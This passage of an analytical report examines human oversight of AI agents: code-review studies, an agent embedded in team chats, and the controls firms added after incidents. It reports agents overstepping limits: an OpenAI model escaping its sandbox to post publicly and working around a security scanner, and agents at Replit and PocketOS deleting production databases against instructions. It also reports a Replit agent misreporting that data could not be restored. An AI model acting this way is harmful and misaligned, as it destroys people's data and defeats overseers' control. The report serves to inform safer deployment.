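*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI-related code from 224 organisations and counts a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI were reviewed, a share that held steady from early 2024. The rate for changes with a trace of AI was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

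That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it. The review rate for "fleet operators", a name that suggests people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. At the company that doubled its output, too, AI-authored changes were no less likely to receive a human review than the same author's other changes in the same month. Both results suggest that human review becomes rarer where people produce a great deal, and that whether a change is labeled as AI-written matters less than volume. But AI use was traceable in only 17 percent of the public changes by the end of the period, and the comparison group probably includes AI-written code that left no trace.

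Newman and colleagues asked reviewers how their job had changed. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. All four authors worked or had interned at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. Of the 322 people who answered the questions on how review had changed, 71 percent said they now concentrated more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem.

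That could be a better use of a reviewer's time, because an AI reviewer can catch a misnamed variable while a person considers whether customers need the feature. But interviewees also described the shift as a response to having too much to read. In the survey, 44 percent of respondents said code authors now discussed a design with them less before submitting it, while 20 percent disagreed, so a reviewer may first hear of a design when the code is finished. Half also found code review less useful for learning new coding approaches, which adds to the worry that overseers lose skill.

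Developers who used AI for review were no less likely than others to report difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Those with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try it, so this doesn't show that AI review fails to save time. Respondents gave the best ratings to organisational measures, such as allowing time for review, and to moving work back to the author. For example, a firm can require authors to run an AI review and fix what it finds before they ask a colleague to look.

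### Why more code leads to few extra releases

If people can't check code as fast as agents write it, less of it may reach customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this effect among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They combined public records with internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools they studied. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier.

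The number of commits rose by about 140 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent, excluding work by agents that run on their own. With those agents included, commits rose by as much as 180 percent. The effect shrank at almost every stage from writing code to releasing it. Agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code, raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

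Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work, such as review, coordination and design. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of A and the human work stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where θ is the weight on the previous stage's output and ρ reflects how easily that output can replace human work. Their best fit has θ at 0.75 and ρ at −3, which means that the previous stage's output is a poor substitute for human work. Tripling the code would then raise the next stage's output by 53 percent, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 59 percent.

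They call the model highly stylised, and they fitted it to autocomplete, which only suggests code as a developer types. Agents did better than the model predicts. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of files changed by 187 percent, presumably because they also help with later stages.

The model doesn't separate review from the other human work at each stage, so it can't show that review is the cause. A team that releases on the first of each month may put three times as many changes into each release. Developers may also use agents to try ideas they never planned to release. A project with only one developer has no colleague to review its changes, so something else must be holding it back. The estimates also stop about 30 weeks after a developer started using the tool, so they may miss part of the effect.

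Demand may be another limit, and faster review would not increase it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps generally rose in the marketplaces they examined, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

The case of the company that doubled its merged pull requests also calls for caution, because a firm can remove a bottleneck in review by reviewing less. If developers release nearly all the code they write, that may mean nobody is checking the changes, whereas a wide gap between the two may mean that people are still stopping bad ones. To tell which is happening, a firm would need to know why each change stalled and what happened after release to the changes that no person had read.

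### Work that never reaches a reviewer

Code changes are easier to check because they arrive in one place, with a named author and a list of every changed line. An agent that takes part in a team's chats, documents and bug reports leaves its work in many places, and it may be no one's job to check it.

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, an agent of this kind at a large technology company. The agent had its own account and could act without being asked, for example by scheduling a meeting after reading a chat discussion. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. All the authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, and some of them built the agent. The developers did not take part in the interviews or the analysis, though they reviewed the finished paper.

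The agent made many of its mistakes because no team had written down the relevant rules. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it took differences between an old draft and a newer one for contradictions. One morning, a team's developers found a batch of comments about these false errors and lost time dealing with them. The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it mistook a senior member of the team for someone who fixes bugs.

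In another case, a participant told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, and the agent posted a link to the unfinished file. The agent had permission to open the file, and the colleagues may have had it too, but the agent didn't recognise that the participant didn't want anyone to look yet. A firm can't easily cover this with a list of permitted actions, because sharing the link may become acceptable as soon as the poster is ready.

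The agent could also weaken checks that people already carried out. One participant said colleagues had stopped answering requests for help in the chat because they saw the agent's reaction and assumed someone was dealing with the problem, which left the participant without help.

Correcting the agent was harder than reverting a code change. When it made a series of edits in a shared document, the software had no easy way to isolate them, trace them or undo them together. Qadri and colleagues recommend clear labels for an agent's actions and a way to reverse a whole sequence at once. Without labels, a team would have to find the agent's edits before reviewing them.

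Some of the agent's unprompted work was valuable. It privately told one participant that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and the participant was glad of the correction. Another participant said the agent had found a fault in a way no person would have tried. Turning off all unprompted work would have prevented these successes as well as the false alarms.

### Who trusts the agent, and who answers for it?

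Participants compared the agent to a new colleague who should earn independence. One team gave it only small tasks within its own chat, where people could correct mistakes before they reached anyone else. A participant who lost trust in it early began to ignore it, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

An agent has a harder time earning trust than a junior employee because its abilities are so uneven. A person who can debug difficult code can usually also tell when a colleague is joking, but Team Agent couldn't always. A manager who finds ten of its bug reports excellent still knows little about how it will behave in a group chat. Participants also couldn't see what their corrections had changed. One told the agent to respond less often and it agreed, but the participant didn't know where it had stored the instruction.

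Responsibility was just as unclear. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. An administrator in each team set the agent's default access, and the agent was supposed to send private messages only to people who had agreed to receive them. Yet one participant who received messages could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to this. The safeguard depended on how the administrator set it up and explained it.

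Some people therefore made their own arrangements, such as moving conversations about hiring to chats the agent could not read. Qadri and colleagues argue that firms should instead name who is responsible for an agent's actions, agree on rules with each team and give the agent more freedom gradually. They did not test whether this reduces mistakes. The interviews also can't show how often the agent went wrong. The researchers chose people with both good and bad opinions of it, and four of the 17 had used it for only a week.

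### Keeping the organization in the loop

The teams at the technology company were working out by trial and error how to oversee AI. Herrmann recommends that firms plan this oversight. He uses the phrase "keeping the organization in the loop" to mean that specialists should discuss the AI's output together, adapt how they work and refine the rules the AI follows, rather than leave oversight to the one person at the screen.

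Herrmann's examples come from two case studies and concern predictive maintenance. To illustrate the idea, suppose a system warns that a pump will fail within a week. A technician working alone can accept or ignore the warning. If the firm treats the warning as a shared task, the technician opens the pump, records its condition and discusses it with the people who run the pump and those who maintain the system. They may find that the system classifies a harmless vibration as wear and change the threshold, which improves later warnings.

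Unlike a second reviewer, the group can change the system as well as reject its output. The company that doubled its output could apply the same idea by collecting the errors reviewers find and using them to decide which kinds of change always need a human reader.

Herrmann also argues that a good job includes planning, doing and checking a whole piece of work, and that firms should not leave people with only the marginal tasks. A developer who spends the day approving finished changes has a poor job by this standard, even if the firm records a human review of every one.

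All of this takes staff time, and Herrmann accepts that managers will need convincing. He writes that firms using AI that makes mistakes can either limit themselves to systems that have proved reliable or use less reliable ones under strict human oversight. Strict oversight is much less appealing if it takes as long as the original work. He presents the arrangements in his chapter as possible variations rather than best practice, so they are more useful as ideas than as proof that group oversight catches more errors.

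Apart from Herrmann's chapter, these studies come from software and technology companies. None of them measured how well people check agents' finished work in customer service, banking or health care, so there is little evidence for many firms that use agents. Agents' work may also be easiest to check in software, where developers have a record of each change, can test it before release and can often undo it afterwards. In Pan and colleagues' insurance cases, by contrast, clear signs of an error came late.

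The kitchenware shop faces a similar problem. The twenty refunds its supervisor reviews are all ones the agent paid, so the sample never includes a refund that was wrongly refused. The supervisor would also have to review refusals, and probably call some of the customers, to learn whether the agent had treated them fairly.

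## What do firms change after an agent oversteps?

An agent oversteps when it does something nobody authorised, even if its permissions made the action possible. A supervisor who finds that an agent issued a bad refund, for example, can just recover the money or can also change what the agent is able to do. Few firms describe such events in public, and when reporters describe them first, the firm often disputes the account.

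### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that can work on one problem for very long periods without help. The model ran in a sandbox that should have blocked outside access, and OpenAI monitored its use.

During an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat app. The contest's rules ask entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, so the model got past the sandbox and opened a public one. Earlier models had given up at the sandbox.

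The harm was small, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. Staff quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those came from an agent running on an Anthropic model. Closing a pull request doesn't make people forget what they read, though a firm might log the post as reversible because anyone can close the request. If the model had published customer records, the same quick response would have come too late to keep them private.

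In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner. It described what it was doing in its comments to the user, so the evidence was in the record. But the existing checks assessed each action separately, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and made it easier for users to inspect what an agent had done. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. This restores human approval, but only when the monitor raises an alarm. The person deciding is also the one waiting for the result, an arrangement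 that Mitchell and colleagues advise firms to avoid.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The company rated all the actions the safeguards missed as low-severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine if it had not timed out. If OpenAI based its rating on the harm the command caused rather than the harm it could have caused, the rating understates the risk.

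OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks it reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had also begun adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less. The company says this did not weaken the safeguards, but it did not publish the monitor's miss rates before and after the change.

The first round of changes soon proved insufficient. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR later reported. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident as one reason to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists the changes, which include strengthening sandboxes, cutting models off from the internet, reducing privileges, collecting more logs and monitoring models' reasoning more widely.

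OpenAI had built the new monitor for staff using the model in their work, so the break-in doesn't show that the monitor failed. But the GitHub post had also come from an evaluation, so the company already had reason to worry about agents leaving a test environment. It seems to have tightened one part of its operations before the others.

### Replit separates test data from live data

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software for customers. The agent deleted his live production database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change.

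The agent could change live data, and only an instruction protected that data. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it by hand. A firm that asks an agent whether its mistake is reversible may give up on data it could still save.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion should "never be possible". Within days he said the company had started to separate customers' development databases, used for building and testing, from their production databases. He also announced better tools for restoring earlier versions and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and an inquiry. Tom's Hardware took his reply to mean that a code freeze would hold in future.

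Masad's main remedy was to keep test data and live data in separate databases, which doesn't require anyone to approve more actions. An agent that makes the same mistake would then destroy only test data, whether or not the user is watching. The separation is also likely to last longer than a promise to be careful, since someone would have to remove it to restore the danger. But Replit announced these changes in the week after an embarrassing failure, and the announcements don't show how completely it carried them out or whether customers can switch the separation off.

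### The same weakness at PocketOS

Nine months later, in April 2026, another agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. The firm was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database and its backups.

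Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* identifies several missing controls. The agent used a credential it had found in an unrelated file. The credential was meant for managing website domains, but Railway gave every credential of that kind full permissions. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion, and it stored the backups in the same place as the live data. The agent's set-up also did not require a person to approve destructive commands.

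PocketOS had written rules for the agent. When its founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model can write a plausible explanation of almost any action afterwards, so this text, which several news outlets called a confession, is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. It does show that the rules were available to the agent and did not stop it. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes Crane's conclusion that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

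The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. Rental companies lost access to recent bookings and had to reconstruct them. Reports disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says the company could not fully recover the past few months of data, and The Indian Express describes a partial backup with significant gaps. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says the company recovered its data two days later. The reports may describe different stages of the recovery.

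Railway made the only specific change on record, adding a delay before deletions. The delay gives every Railway customer time to notice and cancel a deletion, but it doesn't reduce the access a stray credential provides. Crane called for stricter controls and better backups, but it is unclear from these accounts what PocketOS changed in its own systems.

### What Amazon did and did not require

Amazon has had two disputed episodes. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says a tool that shows customers their cloud spending went down in one of the company's 39 regions, reportedly for 13 hours. Significant changes normally need approval from several people. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made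 Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which summarises the Financial Times' reporting, says Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended, so the changes went ahead without that approval.

Amazon blamed user error and called the event extremely limited. It said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person working by hand. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Both accounts nevertheless describe permissions that allowed too much. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review, in which a colleague must check before someone gets access to live production systems. Of all the changes in these cases, this is the clearest return to human approval. Amazon denied a second incident reported by the Financial Times.

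In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. An outage on 2 March reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders, and another on 5 March to 6.3 million. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

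Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and specifically that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off (Fortune, 2026). It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. According to Amazon, an engineer in that incident followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have.

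Internal documents complicate that account. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes two versions of a briefing seen by the Financial Times. The earlier version named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages. Someone may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong. The executive in charge also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

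Amazon imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 critical systems, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. NDTV reports that each change needed two reviews before it could go live. In a statement to Canadian Occupational Safety, Amazon disputed the senior sign-off rule but not the reset.

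Amazon probably tightened review of every change to these systems, including changes made without AI. The claim about senior engineers may be a garbled version of that, or an early plan that the company dropped. Either way, it is unsafe to cite Amazon as a firm that made senior staff approve all AI-assisted code.

The March incident also differs from the others because the agent only gave advice. A person read the advice and acted on it, so a human was already in the loop. A second reviewer might have caught the mistake, or might have trusted the same wiki. A limit on how far any single change can spread would have helped no matter who was wrong.

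Amazon says it addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but it does not name a new technical limit. If this account is complete, the incident comes closest to a documented case in which little changed. Guidance helps only if engineers follow it, and an outdated page of internal guidance was part of the original problem.

The reset was temporary and should have ended around June, and it is unclear whether the extra reviews outlasted it. Amazon also had reasons to want faster work with fewer people. Its leaders had set a goal for 80 percent of developers to use Kiro each week, Engadget reported, and the company cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Engineers told the Financial Times that the layoffs had left them with more urgent incidents to handle, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruption,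 but extra reviews still take staff time.

By October, Amazon's engineering leaders were telling engineers to make AI part of their daily work as soon as possible. The memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, says the company prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. It calls measures such as AI use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that they could do harm as targets, but it also says they correlate well with the results Amazon wants. Engineers who know their manager is counting code changes have a reason to hurry through reviews, even without a target.

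### Which controls come back

| Case | Human approval | Narrower access | Monitoring or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | The user decides whether to continue after an alarm | Stronger isolation and fewer privileges, announced in August after a further incident | Software follows the whole sequence of actions |
| Replit | None announced | Separate development and production databases | Easier restoring of earlier versions |
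| PocketOS | None reported | None reported | The hosting company delays deletions |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Peer review before access to live systems | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Additional reviews on critical systems for 90 days, according to press reports | None reported | Automated reliability checks |

None of these firms responded by making people approve every action. Firms that brought back human approval required it for a few important things, such as access to live systems or sessions that had set off an alarm. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. It also avoids some of the approval fatigue from constant prompts, as long as alarms stay rare and reviewers have time.

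The firms made technical changes to the part of the system where the damage had occurred. Replit separated databases after losing one, and Railway delayed deletions after a deletion. These changes are sensible, but they don't address other kinds of mistakes. A delay on deletions, for example, would not stop an agent from publishing the same data or filling it with errors.

Long before they had AI agents, firms used the controls that were missing in the two database cases: they kept test systems apart from live ones, limited what each credential could do and stored backups separately. Either deletion could have warned other firms, but in October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. If that report is accurate, at least one more organisation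 gave an agent this kind of access more than a year after Replit's failure.

OpenAI's case is more mixed, because some of its controls were in place before the harm and the more specific safeguards came afterwards. From the start, OpenAI restricted access and monitored use, which made it easier to notice the problem and pause. But its tests had missed behaviour that appeared only in long runs, so it could not have designed every safeguard in advance.

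### Why public cases mislead

Public cases overrepresent firms that added controls after harm, because harm is usually what makes a case public. Suppose 1,000 firms run coding agents, and 900 keep them away from live data from the start. Five of the other 100 lose data, appear in the news and then add the same restriction. Every firm in the news would have added it after an accident, although 900 of the 905 firms with the restriction had it from the start. Pan and colleagues' interviews show that some teams restrict agents before release.

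Small failures also go unreported. If the kitchenware shop's payment system rejects an €80 refund because it exceeds the €50 cap, nobody writes an article about it. If the agent overpays by €10 and the clerk quietly corrects it, there may be no record at all. A firm that changes nothing after a larger mistake has even less reason to tell anyone.

The known cases also came to light in different ways. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses online, reporters obtained Amazon's internal documents, and OpenAI published its own account. OpenAI has an interest in concluding, as it does, that releasing a model gradually and learning from its failures works. Amazon sells the tools involved, so it has an interest in not blaming AI. Customers who lose data may prefer to blame the agent or the hosting company rather than their own set-up.

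Larger collections of incidents help only partly. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. But a collection of failures cannot show how often agents fail or what the firms without failures did differently. To learn that, researchers would need reports of near misses as well as accidents, and would have to return to the same firms a year later to see which new controls were still working.

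### What the law requires

So far, most of the pressure in these cases has come from customers, reporters and the cost of the damage. The EU AI Act adds a legal duty of human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Firms that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

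The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Until those dates, these parts of the Act do not require oversight, though a firm may adopt similar measures voluntarily or because a customer demands them.

In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Like the EU's rules on hiring, the ban protects people from a particular kind of decision. Neither law is aimed at a coding agent that deletes a database or an engineer who follows bad advice, so firms would still have to decide for themselves how to prevent most of the accidents described here.

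Under either law, a manager could still confirm a decision without examining it. To guard against this, the EU Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, though, since in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about agents' risks were no more careful.
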